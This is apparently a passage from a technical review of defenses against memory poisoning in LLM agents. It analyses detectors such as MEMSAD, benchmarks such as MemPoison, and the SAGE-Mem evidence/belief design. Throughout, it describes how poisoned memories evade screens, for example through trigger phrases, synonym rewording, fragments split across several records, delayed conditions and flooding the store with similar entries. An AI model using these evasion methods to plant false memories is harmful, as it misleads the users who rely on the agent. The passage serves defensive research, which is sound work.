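Suppose the employee has recently asked how to book a train, how to claim expenses and when a meeting starts. The memory naming Harbour Travel has similarities of 0.70, 0.32 and 0.18 with these questions. The maximum is 0.70 and the mean is 0.40, so the score is 0.55. If harmless memories score 0.38 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.48, so MEMSAD rejects the memory. These similarities are invented, but the threshold is close to the published ones.

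### Gradient coupling and the guarantee

A gradient is the direction in which a small change raises a quantity fastest. If MEMSAD used only the highest similarity, its score would be exactly the quantity that determines whether the agent retrieves the memory for the closest question in $H$. The two would have the same gradient, which is what "gradient-coupled" means. An attacker who gradually shifted the embedding to look less suspicious would also make the memory harder to retrieve. This is true of any score $D = g(R)$ that rises with the retrieval similarity $R$, because

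$$\nabla D = g'(R)\,\nabla R, \qquad g'(R) > 0$$

The coupling does not cover a targeted question that isn't in the history. It is also weaker for the combined score MEMSAD uses, because an embedding can become less similar to the other questions while staying just as similar to the targeted one.

Gowda also states a guarantee that MEMSAD will catch a poisoned memory if its similarity to the targeted question exceeds that of every harmless reference memory by more than $\kappa\hat\sigma + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the possible error in the threshold (at most 0.044 with 50 reference memories, at 95% confidence). The guarantee assumes that all embeddings have length 1, and that the targeted question is already in the history and is not an outlier there.

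These conditions don't seem to be sufficient. If a planted memory with similarities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0 replaced the Harbour Travel memory in the example above, it would score 0.475, just under the threshold, and MEMSAD would store it. Yet if no harmless memory has a similarity above 0.40 with the question about trains, the gap is 0.30, about twice the required 0.144. The appendix derives a stricter condition for the combined score, which this example doesn't meet. The appendix also assumes that some harmless memory already has a similarity to the targeted question close to the threshold, which would often be false when the agent knows little about the topic.

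### Detection rates for three attacks

The main test used 1,000 synthetic memories (such as reminders, preferences and calendar events) and three published attacks. In AgentPoison, the attacker can write directly to the store, and the poison takes effect when a question contains a trigger phrase. A MINJA attacker can only ask the agent questions and relies on it to save the results. InjecMEM needs a single interaction and plants text meant to match many questions.

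| Attack | Caught | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, ordinary questions in the history | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| AgentPoison, questions with the trigger in the history | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| MINJA | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% |
| InjecMEM | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4% to 48% |

MEMSAD's perfect result for AgentPoison requires questions containing the attacker's trigger, which a defender would not normally have before the attack. With ordinary questions, which are more realistic, it caught none of the AgentPoison entries. Its results for MINJA and InjecMEM varied between tests. With 200 stored memories, it caught all the MINJA entries and 40% of the InjecMEM entries.

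A detector with low recall can be nearly useless when agents share a memory. In a simulation with 20 such agents, the poison reached 90% of them in 14 steps whether or not MEMSAD was running.

MEMSAD flagged none of 1,000 harmless memories in each of 20 trials. But a later test, also with 1,000 memories and $\kappa = 2$, found false positive rates of 9.0% and 13.8% even when the calibration questions matched the agent's subject. Gowda does not explain the difference. If the scores of harmless memories followed a normal distribution, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would flag 2.3% of them. At that rate, with 40% recall and one poisoned write in 1,000, about 1.7% of the rejected memories would be poisoned.

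The paper's headline result is 100% recall with no false positives, from a combination that rejects a memory if MEMSAD or either of two other tests rejects it. One of those tests alone has a false positive rate of 1%, so the combination's rate must be at least 1%. The 100% recall is also doubtful for MINJA. Gowda credits it to MEMSAD because the agent's automatic saving bypasses the watermark test, which looks for a hidden mark on legitimate entries. But MEMSAD caught only 40% of MINJA entries in the main evaluation, and the remaining test caught 7%.

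### When someone starts a new job

Most anomaly detectors flag memories that differ from those already stored. Someone who starts a new job will mention new colleagues, software and deadlines, and many of these legitimate memories will look anomalous at once. Gowda tested one such detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an embedding lies from the average harmless one, adjusted for how much harmless embeddings usually vary. It flagged 96.4% of harmless memories because ordinary memories cover so many subjects.

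A more lenient threshold can avoid these false positives but lets more attacks through. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested a detector on false notes saying that an agent had already completed a safety check. The detector scored each note's familiarity by how many words it shared with the agent's ordinary notes on other subjects, and flagged notes with low scores. With a threshold chosen to keep the genuine notes, it flagged only 6 of 24 attack variants. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded false ones scored between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could have separated them well. The detector was meant to represent several defenses, including MEMSAD, but MEMSAD flags memories that are too close to recent questions, so this experiment does not test it. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories still steered 43% of the agent's responses despite a novelty filter.

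MEMSAD would probably store the first memory about a new job, because the employee has not asked about the job yet. But after a week of questions about a new project, a memory recording its deadline would be close to many entries in the history. If the threshold still came from the old job, MEMSAD could wrongly reject that memory.

Memories that answer a user's most frequent questions will tend to score highest. MEMSAD's false positives should therefore fall mainly on memories the agent would have used, so each one does more harm than losing an average memory.

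Gowda does not test a new job or project. The closest evidence is a test in which the questions used for calibration differed from those the agent received:

| Questions used to set the threshold | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Same subject | 9.0% to 13.8% |
| Half from the same subject | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% |
| Different subject | 97.4% |

Harmless memories have low similarity to unrelated questions, so calibrating on those questions sets the threshold too low, and nearly every memory exceeds it once real questions arrive. Recalibrating whenever the history changes would limit these false positives, since at most 20% of any set of scores can be more than two standard deviations above their mean. A 20% false positive rate is still very high, and the limit applies only to the reference memories, which may all come from the old job.

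A shorter history also adapts faster. Gowda shows that the best length is proportional to $(\sigma/\Delta)^{2/3}$, where $\Delta$ is how quickly the scores drift. If they drift eight times as fast, the history should be a quarter as long. The result assumes slow drift, but a new job can suddenly change most of a person's questions.

### Why the LLM check scored perfectly

For the LLM check, GPT-4o-mini read each candidate memory and classified it as legitimate or adversarial. It made no mistakes on 20 poisoned and 50 harmless memories for each attack. With samples this small, its true recall for any one attack could be as low as 83%, and its false positive rate as high as 7.1%.

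Gowda warns that the poisoned memories contained explicit commands, which are easy to recognize in text. Detecting them was still not completely trivial, since pattern rules in the same paper caught only 40% to 80% of the poison and flagged 10% of harmless memories. But the result is very weak evidence about poison without commands. Dash and colleagues found that existing prompt injection defenses fail against memories that read like ordinary facts or policies. They recommend comparing candidate memories with what the agent is authorized to store and do, which requires information outside the text.

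A model newer than GPT-4o-mini would probably detect more, but neither it nor MEMSAD could determine from one sentence whether a company uses Harbour Travel. A sentence naming a fake agency instead would have almost the same embedding, so MEMSAD would usually store both sentences or reject both.

The two methods have different weaknesses. An LLM check may accept a command rephrased as innocent advice, while MEMSAD could still catch it if it stayed close to the targeted questions. Gowda argues for using both for this reason, but the paper does not test the LLM check on rephrased poison. MEMSAD misses poisoned memories about subjects nobody has asked about recently. Neither method, as tested, would recognize harm that arises only when several records are combined.

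MEMSAD is also vulnerable to synonym substitution, which barely changes a memory's embedding. A poisoned memory just above the threshold can fall below it and remain easy to retrieve. In one test, 80% to 100% of reworded memories evaded MEMSAD with almost no loss of retrieval. This probably overstates the effect of rewording, since MEMSAD already missed 60% of MINJA entries, 80% of InjecMEM entries and, with ordinary questions, all AgentPoison entries in the main test. The paper's results are also inconsistent, because another table shows MEMSAD catching 80% of reworded MINJA entries. An extended version that also compares short sequences of characters caught 40% of reworded InjecMEM entries, up from none, but the paper does not report its false positive rate.

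### Whether one millisecond includes the embedding

MEMSAD took 0.8 ms per memory on an Apple laptop or desktop chip, with 20 questions in its history. The LLM check took 1.16 to 1.27 s. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* independently reports about 1.2 s for one GPT-4o-mini call, so the LLM check's timing seems reliable for that model.

Gowda doesn't say whether the 0.8 ms includes computing the candidate's embedding, but it probably doesn't. The stated computational complexity depends only on the number of questions and the length of each vector, not on the embedding model. A faster version that searches the questions approximately takes 0.3 ms and needs the same embedding. If both times included computing the embedding, that step would have to take less than 0.3 ms, which is implausibly fast for a laptop or desktop.

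The omission doesn't matter much if the screen can reuse an embedding that the memory system would compute anyway. If the screen needs its own embedding, the delay could be far longer than 1 ms, as it is for Memgar.

### Mem0's rewriting as an accidental defense

Gowda also compared a plain vector store, which keeps text as it arrives, with Mem0, which has a language model rewrite it before storage. Without any screen, the share of targeted questions for which the agent retrieved poison was:

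| Attack | Plain vector store | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 14% | 0% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 5% |

AgentPoison depends on carefully optimized wording, which Mem0's rewriting removed, but InjecMEM's general-purpose text survived almost unchanged. Rewriting would probably also preserve a plainly stated falsehood, since the model is meant to keep the meaning. Rewriting, like compaction, can hide where a claim came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes this risk for an agent's summaries of web pages.

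Mem0 took about 3 s per entry, compared with under 1 ms for the plain store. That time may be out of date. Mem0 says in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that an April redesign replaced two model passes with one and roughly halved extraction time. Gowda published the revised paper in May but doesn't say which Mem0 version was tested.

The redesign could also affect security. Mem0 now adds new facts without overwriting old ones, so a planted falsehood can remain in the store beside a later correction. It also gives facts from the agent the same weight as facts from the user, so an agent that repeats a planted claim may store it again. Someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether either change undoes the protection against AgentPoison.

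The LLM check takes 1,000 times as long as the embedding test, but the relative difference in total write time is much smaller for developers who already use Mem0, because they wait for its rewriting with or without a screen. A 1.2 s check would lengthen a 3 s write by 40%, or a 1.5 s write by 80%.

### Sending only borderline memories to a model

Gowda suggests running MEMSAD on every memory and using the LLM check only for borderline ones. The screen would store memories below a lower limit, reject those above an upper limit and send the rest to the model. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues designed their hospital screen on a similar principle, with the model called only when cheaper checks were inconclusive. If a share $b$ of memories is borderline, the average delay is

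$$1\text{ ms} + b \times 1{,}200\text{ ms}$$

If 5% of writes are borderline, the average is 61 ms. About 95% of writes take 1 ms and the other 5% still take 1.2 s, so, as with Hindsight's cache, no individual write takes the average time. If an agent saves 20 memories in a session and each has an independent 5% chance of being borderline, there is a 64% chance that at least one has to wait for the model. Model calls fall from 10,000 per 10,000 writes to 500, and the bill falls in proportion.

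Gowda did not test the layered design, but the results for different values of $\kappa$ allow an estimate. With 200 stored memories, MEMSAD flagged 10% of harmless entries at $\kappa = 1$, 5% at $\kappa = 1.5$ and none at $\kappa = 2$. It caught 80%, 60% and 40% of InjecMEM entries at these settings. The estimate below assumes that the model catches 80% of the poisoned entries it receives and rejects 5% of harmless ones.

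| Memories sent to the model | Average delay | Recall on InjecMEM | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with rejection above $\kappa = 2$ | 1 ms | 40% | 0% |
| Those between $\kappa = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 2$ | 61 ms | 56% | 0.25% |
| Those between $\kappa = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$ | 121 ms | 72% | 0.5% |
| All, without MEMSAD | 1,200 ms | 80% | 5% |

Lowering the bottom of the band catches more poison but sends more harmless memories to the model, which adds delay and more chances of rejecting a good one. The wider band nearly matches the recall of the LLM check alone, with a tenth of the false positives. This is encouraging, but the InjecMEM rates are all multiples of 20%, so they probably come from only five poisoned memories. The model may also make more mistakes on borderline memories than on average ones.

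A better model would not catch poison that scores below the band, because it would never receive those entries. With the wider band, even a perfect model would leave recall at 80%. When the history contains ordinary questions, MEMSAD may score AgentPoison entries too low to reach any narrow band.

The upper limit matters if MEMSAD's false positive rate is closer to 13.8% than to zero. Rejecting everything above $\kappa = 2$ would then lose about 1,380 of every 10,000 legitimate memories. The developer could remove the upper limit and send these memories to the model too. If the model checked only memories above $\kappa = 2$, the false positive rate would fall to about 0.7% and the average delay would be about 167 ms. But the model would also accept some of the poison that MEMSAD flagged, so recall on InjecMEM would fall from 40% to 32%.

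## Poisoned records that look harmless when written

Gowda's layered screen would send doubtful memories to a model but would still judge them one at a time. Some poisoned memories look harmless on their own and cause harm only later, when the agent combines them with other memories or starts a particular kind of task. The July 2026 benchmark *MemPoison* tests write screens and other defenses against such records.

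### Three levels of harm

The benchmark has 1,227 cases at three levels:

- In 353 single-record cases, one stored record contains the harmful content, so a careful reader could spot it at the time of writing.
- In 253 multi-record cases, several records each look plausible, and the harm arises only when the agent retrieves them together.
- In 621 delayed cases, a record has no harmful effect on ordinary tasks but changes the agent's behavior when a later task meets a certain condition.

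The researchers ran each case twice, once with only harmless memories and once with the poison added. The agent retrieved three memories for each task. The corruption rate is the share of poisoned runs in which the agent's response matched the attacker's goal.

They tested ten models and three kinds of memory store. One store keeps whole passages, one splits them into short facts, and one keeps passages with summaries. With no defense, the average corruption rate was 62.6%. It was lowest for GPT-4o (55%) and highest for GPT-5 (67%), so newer models don't necessarily resist better. Splitting passages into facts helped a little, with a rate of 57% compared with 68% for whole passages.

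These rates probably overstate the danger. The researchers generated 12,760 cases, narrowed them to 2,575 and had people review those. The reviewers repaired many multi-record cases whose fragments had failed to combine as intended, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an attacker's first attempt would work. A word-matching program then labeled the responses. When people checked a sample of its labels, they confirmed 193 of the responses it had labeled as corrupted but found another 63 ambiguous. If that sample is typical, the true rates could be about a quarter lower.

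The benchmark's reviewers often rejected single-record cases because the harmful content was too obvious, so a filter would probably catch more crude attacks than the benchmark suggests.

### Corruption with and without defenses

*MemPoison* tests a dozen defenses. The most informative are these:

- The consistency check rejects a candidate that seems to contradict or overwrite a trusted memory.
- The novelty filter rejects a candidate whose words and addresses are mostly new to the store.
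- Source weighting rejects nothing. At retrieval, it multiplies each memory's relevance by a trust weight, from 1.0 for the original context to 0.3 for messages from other agents.
- The LLM check gives a small model, Qwen3-8B, the candidate, its source and a shortened summary of the store.
- PromptGuard is Meta's classifier, here applied to memory writes.

| Defense | Single-record | Multi-record | Delayed | All cases |
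|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Source weighting | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Novelty filter | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| PromptGuard | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| LLM check | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Consistency, novelty and source weighting together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

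The 1,227 cases are variations on 373 scenarios, so they are not all independent. When the researchers gave each scenario equal weight, combining the three defenses still produced the lowest corruption rate, at 9.1% (95% interval 7.4% to 11.0%).

Source weighting barely affected single-record and delayed poison but cut multi-record corruption by two thirds. A multi-record attack needs all its fragments among the three retrieved memories, so pushing one fragment down to fourth place breaks the attack. This protection would probably be weaker in an agent that retrieves ten memories, as Bhowmik's did. Without a defense, multi-record corruption rose sharply when the researchers let the agent retrieve more memories.

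How an agent searches its memory can matter about as much as screening. In a separate test on Mem0 with 500 stored records, searching by embeddings alone gave a corruption rate of about 21%, compared with roughly 40% when the search also matched keywords. The embedding search also gave better accuracy on harmless tasks.

### What the filters do to legitimate memories

Accuracy on harmless tasks hardly changed under most of these defenses. It was 94.4% with no defense and 93.8% with the three combined. These figures are almost no evidence about false positives, because the consistency check and the novelty filter store the harmless context in this test without checking it, so they could not have rejected any of it.

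The calibration is more worrying because, for filters with an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep only 85% of legitimate memories, which implies a false positive rate of around 15%. If one write in 1,000 were poisoned, even a filter that caught every poisoned write would have a precision of only 0.7%, meaning that about 0.7% of the writes it rejected would be poisoned.

The consistency check looks especially likely to reject legitimate corrections. It calculates a risk score for each pair of candidate and trusted memory:

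$$r = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u$$

Here $a$ measures how many words the two share, $s$ indicates that they give different addresses (such as web or email), and $u$ indicates that the candidate contains words announcing a change. The check rejects the candidate if its highest score exceeds 0.58. Suppose Harbour Travel moves its booking page and the employee tells the assistant. If $s$ and $u$ are both 1, they contribute 0.55, so a word overlap of 7% is enough for rejection, and the agency's name alone might provide that. The assistant would then keep sending people to the old page.

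To see the effect of putting security above everything else, the researchers tested a control that rejects every update. They first removed the information needed for each task from the agent's initial memory, then supplied it as a legitimate update. The corruption rate was 3.7%, but only 2.2% of these tasks were answered correctly because the control also rejected the information the agent needed.

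The remaining 3.7% can't come from stored poison, because the control stored none. It probably reflects guesses by the model and labeling errors. The consistency check's 4.8% on single-record poison is therefore close to the lowest rate any defense could reach on this benchmark.

Blanket rejection also gives a minimum standard for other filters. Discarding updates at random would lower corruption in rough proportion to the share discarded. To match the consistency check's overall rate of 20.1%, a random filter would have to discard about

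$$\frac{62.6 - 20.1}{62.6 - 3.7} \approx 72\%$$

of all updates. (It could discard somewhat fewer if it judged each fragment of a multi-record attack separately.) An agent that normally got 94% of tasks right would then manage only about 28% of those that depend on an update. The consistency check is better than this if it rejects fewer than 72% of legitimate updates, which is a very low bar. *MemPoison* reports the update test only for blanket rejection, so it is unclear how far above the bar the real filters are.

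### The limit of judging one write at a time

The researchers argue that write-time filters can't reliably detect some poisoned records because they can check only the candidate, its source and the present store, not later records or tasks. If two agents with identical histories receive the same plausible record, it may be the opening fragment of an attack in one case and an ordinary fact in the other. However good the checking model is, it has the same information in both cases and must make the same decision, so it either rejects a legitimate memory or stores part of an attack.

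The argument is correct for the first fragment but much weaker for the last. By then the other fragments are already stored, so a filter that checked them all together could detect the combination before it was complete. *MemPoison* presents the fragments in order and lets filters use what is already stored. However, its consistency check compares the candidate with one trusted memory at a time, and its LLM check receives only a shortened summary, which may omit the fragment that matters. The 22% corruption that remains with each filter is a limitation of these two filters, and a better one might reduce it.

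Blocking a single fragment would often be enough. The researchers scored how closely a response matched the attacker's goal, then removed fragments from the retrieved memories and ran the task again. Removing two fragments together lowered the score by 0.478 on average. The drops from removing each one alone added up to 0.654, which is 0.176 more than the joint drop. That averages about 0.327 per fragment, so catching one undoes about 68% of the joint effect. The fragments therefore depend on each other to some extent, since the share would be 50% if they worked independently and 100% if both were essential.

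The argument is also weaker for delayed poison. A filter can't determine whether the condition in a record will ever be met, but it can often check whether the result would be harmful if it were. The LLM check cut delayed corruption by 75%, about as much as single-record corruption (73%) and more than multi-record corruption (57%). More delayed poison got through largely because more of it worked without the check. The consistency check's results fit the researchers' account better, with reductions of 89% for single-record poison, 56% for multi-record and 64% for delayed.

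Even with access to future records, a filter might not be able to determine whether the user wants a stored rule or whether a stored fact is true. A false claim can get too high a trust score for the same reason.

### Checking records together

A memory system could check records in groups, but there are too many groups to check them all. A store of 500 records contains 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. A more realistic filter would find the ten stored memories most closely related to each candidate and send them with the candidate to a model in one call. This would take about as many calls as an ordinary LLM check, with more input text in each. The filter would miss a combination if the search didn't find the other fragments, and it would probably cause some new false positives, since a legitimate change of supplier can also be spread across several records.

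The check could instead run at retrieval, on the few memories the agent is about to use. It could then consider those memories together and in light of the task, information that a write-time filter lacks when screening for multi-record and delayed poison. This would add about 1.2 s to each answer at the speed of GPT-4o-mini in Gowda's test. Bhowmik's reranker made many mistakes at this stage, but it judged each memory alone and without the user's question, so checking the memories together with the question might work better.

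Existing designs cover only part of this problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemGov, which tests a limited set of candidate records against constraints supplied in advance. When the records conflict, it returns the constraints they violate, which would help a reviewer understand a false positive. But its constraints on combinations apply only to pairs, and three records can be harmful together even if every pair is acceptable. *A-MemGuard*'s consensus check could fail against a multi-record attack, because two of the attack's fragments would form a majority of three retrieved memories.

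A retrieval check also depends on what the system recorded earlier. *Ground Truth First* (2026) quotes a survey's conclusion that defenses "cannot be retrofitted at retrieval or execution time alone" and need provenance and version records from the time of storage. This seems right, since a later check can't recover sources that compaction has obscured unless the system kept the originals.

Developers could also check a memory again when its role changes. MAPLE-Guard, another system in the survey, checks a memory when an agent first writes it and again when the agent promotes it to a store that other agents share. A record that was harmless in one agent's private notes may be dangerous to an agent with access to payments. Checking at promotion also requires far fewer calls than rescanning everything. If an agent saves 20 memories a day and has 500 in its store, scanning the whole store every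 night would use 25 times as many calls as screening the new writes.

### Finding the cause after something goes wrong

Another way to limit the number of checks is to wait for a visible failure. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a harmful response and the memories the agent retrieved for it. It removes those memories one at a time, replaying the task each time to measure how much less harmful the new response is. It then scores how strongly each memory in the store contradicts related ones. The final ranking weights the replay result at 60% and the contradictions at 40%, and the system deletes the top-ranked memories.

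In stores where 20% of memories were poisoned, this lowered the attack success rate on question answering from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rate at 74% and 70%, respectively. On multi-step agent tasks with 15% of memories poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 80–83% to 0% for all three models tested. The results are impressive, but the question-answering percentages suggest a test of only about ten questions. The main results also omit how many legitimate memories the system deleted.

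The method should work fairly well on multi-record attacks, because removing one fragment undoes much of the harm, which reveals that fragment. Duplicates are harder to detect. If an attacker has planted several copies of a falsehood, removing one changes nothing, since the others still mislead the agent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that replay may be less effective against coordinated memories, and they found a clear limit when poison becomes dense. The contradiction score has a similar weakness because, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* points out, an attacker can plant so many similar entries that they become the norm.

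Replay takes much less computation than screening every write. An agent that retrieves three memories per task needs three replays per failure, so ten failures would take 30 replays, whereas an LLM check on 10,000 writes takes 10,000 calls. Each replay may involve several calls, and it has to run in isolation so that the agent doesn't, for example, repeat a payment. However, replay can start only after the user has been harmed and someone has noticed. A wrong hotel recommendation could easily go unreported.

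The system must then remove the poisoned records without damaging the rest of the store. *MemPoison* reports that deleting the poisoned records and repeating the search corrected between 90% and 96% of corrupted responses, but the researchers knew exactly which records to delete.

Repair is much less reliable when the agent has to do it. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests every stage from planting a memory to repairing the store, and its repair test also checks whether each required benign memory survived. According to Promptfoo's *Persistent Agent Memory Poisoning and Incomplete Repair*, selective repair succeeded in 56.1% of the cases where poisoning had worked, across 24 configurations of agent, memory system and model. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, cautions that these were single runs on invented cases. Repair would probably be easier if the system stored evidence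 separately from the beliefs drawn from it.

### Poison phrased as ordinary fact

If a single record states a plausible falsehood, group checks and replays add little when it is written. In a June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues tested how well prompt-injection defenses detect such records. They divided poisoned text into two types. Strong-signal text contains a detectable pattern, such as an explicit command to the agent. Weak-signal text reads like an ordinary fact, a record of past work or a normal procedure.

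| Defense | Strong-signal poison caught | Weak-signal poison caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory poisoning | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, run here with a 70-billion-parameter model, did best overall but still missed more than half of the weak-signal poison. Its false positive rate was much higher than the 0.07% reported for it on AgentDojo. The study's benchmark includes 2,997 harmless examples, but judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have used only about 300 of them in this comparison. If so, the 95% interval for PromptArmor's false positive rate is 0.2% to 2.9%.

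PIGuard (a later version of Li and Liu's InjecGuard) caught more than twice as much weak-signal poison after retraining, so Dash and colleagues seem too pessimistic about it when they conclude that retraining doesn't meaningfully help. The main problem is false positives. If one write in 1,000 were poisoned, PIGuard's precision would fall from about 10% to 0.9%.

A defense can also look far more effective than it is when it is tested only against a fixed set of attacks. *Hidden in Memory* tested an automatically optimized system prompt that tells models to refuse memory writes from outside content. Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of false memories about user preferences and beliefs before attackers adapted to the prompt, and 64.6% afterwards. The rate rose from 0.4% to 25.2% for DeepSeek V4 and from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero.

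An agent can also reduce its exposure by saving less. Dash and colleagues ran the same model in Hermes and in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, which is more conservative about what it remembers. OpenClaw stored poison phrased as ordinary fact in 8.3% of attempts, and Hermes in 64.5%. Hermes's small memory helps keep out oversized entries, but it may be a disadvantage here. The researchers found that an attacker can more easily fill it and force the agent to summarize, which creates another chance to store poison.

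The stored falsehoods also had less effect in OpenClaw, where they influenced 5.9% of later sessions, compared with 42.1% in Hermes. Overall, about 0.5% of all attempts succeeded from start to finish in OpenClaw and 27% in Hermes. The retention policy accounts for only part of this gap. Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memories only when the agent decides to search for them.

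A stricter retention policy works like a screen inside the agent, and it can also have false positives. If OpenClaw doesn't try to save a useful fact, such as which travel agency the company uses, a log of rejected writes won't show the loss. Dash and colleagues measured how much poison each agent stored but not how many useful facts it failed to save. OpenClaw's low rates could therefore come from selecting memories well or from storing very little.

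## Holding doubtful content instead of blocking it

An agent that saves less to memory stores less poisoned content but also loses useful facts. A memory system can instead keep a doubtful claim and stop the agent from relying on it until more support arrives. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tests one such design, called SAGE-Mem. Pandey works at Mem0, whose memory system Bhowmik and Gowda used in their tests.

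### How evidence becomes belief

SAGE-Mem separates evidence, which records what the agent has observed, from beliefs, which it can treat as reliable. That a web page named Harbour Travel as the company's agency is evidence. That the company uses Harbour Travel is a belief. A claim goes through three gates:

1. The admission gate decides whether to store an observation at all. Observations can come from conversations, web pages, text inside images or captions that a model writes for images.
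2. The sufficiency gate decides whether the claim becomes a belief. If it fails, the claim can stay in memory as evidence.
3. The retrieval gate uses provenance to decide which memories may support the agent's reasoning.

The sufficiency gate has three conditions. The claim must have enough evidence (support), the evidence must trace back to more than one origin (independence), and nothing may contradict the claim (no conflict). Pandey's abstract and project page give no formula or thresholds, so it is unclear whether, for example, two pieces of evidence are enough.

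Support from several sources adds little unless the sources are independent. If three sources each have a 10% chance of naming a fake agency, the chance that all three do is 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if two of them copied the third.

### Results with planted memories

LoCoMo-Adv adds planted content and images to LoCoMo's ten long conversations. Pandey compared SAGE-Mem with two other systems. One is the read-time filter from *MMA* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which scores each retrieved memory by its source, its age and its agreement with other retrieved memories. The other is RSum, which the project page does not explain, but the name suggests that it keeps a running summary.

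| System | Attacks that stored poison | Attacks that led to its retrieval | Score on harmless tasks, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 100% | 15.8% | 0.655 |
| RSum | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.410 |
| SAGE-Mem | 0.4% | at most 0.2% | 0.418 |

MMA's figure is 100% only because it doesn't screen writes. The retrieval rates are a fairer comparison, and SAGE-Mem did much better on them. But SAGE-Mem scored 36% lower than MMA on harmless tasks. The conference abstract of *Before It Persists* gives somewhat different scores, 0.460 for SAGE-Mem and 0.642 for MMA, a drop of 28%.

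Poison can't explain this loss, because almost none reached the agent. The gates probably withheld memories that the agent needed, although MMA and SAGE-Mem may also differ in other ways.

The results only weakly support separating evidence from belief, because RSum did almost as well. It is also unclear whether poison stored as evidence counts as stored. If it does, the admission gate had already refused 99.6% of the attacks, leaving few for the sufficiency gate to stop. Pandey notes that the retrieval rate reflects all three gates together. Running SAGE-Mem without the sufficiency gate would show how much that gate contributes.

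The second benchmark, MM-BrowseComp-Adv, tests agents that browse pages with text and images. Its five attacks include false answers meant to replace correct ones and content planted through images or their captions. SAGE-Mem did much worse here, with 25.5% of attacks storing poison and 56.4% leading to its retrieval. A stricter version for browsing, BrowseGuard-Extended, lowered these rates to 3.7% and 36.9%, but the already low score on harmless tasks fell by about half, from 0.198 to 0.095.

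A narrower version, BrowseGuard, blocked all 388 attempts to replace an answer. Its score was 0.155 under attack and 0.160 without one. This small difference may understate the loss, because the 0.160 appears to be BrowseGuard's own score and may already include the effect of rejecting good memories. Plain SAGE-Mem scored 0.175 under the same attacks. The project page gives 0.3% as the 95% upper limit on the share of these attacks that store poison. If the three runs used the same 388 attempts, the limit should be about 0.8%.

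Neither the SAGE-Mem abstract nor the project page reports latency, token use or storage. SAGE-Mem must use more storage than a screen that discards doubtful claims, and it has to find related evidence before it can promote a claim. A developer could run that search in the background.

### One mention of a house move

Suppose an assistant has a stored memory that an employee lives in Leeds. While asking for help with an invoice, she mentions that she has moved to York. The screen flags this as doubtful because it contradicts that memory. A month later, she asks for a train home from a conference.

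| Treatment | What the system keeps | When the agent can use the new home |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Leeds only | After she mentions York again and the screen accepts it |
| Quarantine | Leeds in memory, York in a review queue | After a reviewer approves York |
| Evidence only | Leeds as a belief, York as evidence | After York becomes a belief, or immediately if the agent may read evidence |

These differences appear only after the first conversation ends. Until then, York is still in the model's context, so the agent can use it even if the screen blocks the write. This is useful if the fact is true but dangerous if it was planted. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* therefore treats a rejected memory reaching the agent's next reasoning step as a separate failure from one entering the store.

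A month later, an agent that blocked the write looks for a train to Leeds, and so does an agent that held it in a review queue nobody has read. An agent that stored it only as evidence does the same if it can use only beliefs, although a second mention of York would add to the first. If the agent can also read evidence marked as unconfirmed, it can ask whether she is going to Leeds or York. This is probably the best outcome, because wrong evidence then leads to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong ticket. The public descriptions of SAGE-Mem don't specify how its retrieval gate would handle this case.

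The conflict condition is also a problem, because York contradicts Leeds however often she mentions it. The system therefore needs some way to retire the old address. Her repeated statements may not count as independent, because they all come from her. A delivery confirmation with the new address would be independent, but the agent might not see one for months.

### True facts that people state once

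People rarely repeat a fact just to convince an assistant. Singh found that most LoCoMo questions concern facts that people state once or that don't keep changing. On 385 of these questions, a system that weighed all the evidence did no better than one that kept the newest statement. A rule that requires repeated support would lose many facts that people state only once, which may explain part of SAGE-Mem's low score on LoCoMo-Adv.

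Singh's synthetic test of changing facts is closer to the house move. When a fact had changed recently, choosing the most frequent statement never gave the right answer, while choosing the newest always did. When the fact had stayed the same and some later statements were false, the most frequent statement was always right and the newest was right 42% of the time. Requiring repetition therefore favors old facts, even when they are no longer true.

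Lu and colleagues found something similar with MMA. On LoCoMo, the version that ignored agreement between memories did best. They concluded that agreement matters when memories conflict but is optional when relevant memories are sparse.

One option is to accept a fact about the user, such as a home address, after the user states it once. This would handle the house move well. The exception should not cover company recommendations, because the promotional prompts that Microsoft found also arrive through the user's own input.

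### Sources with a shared origin

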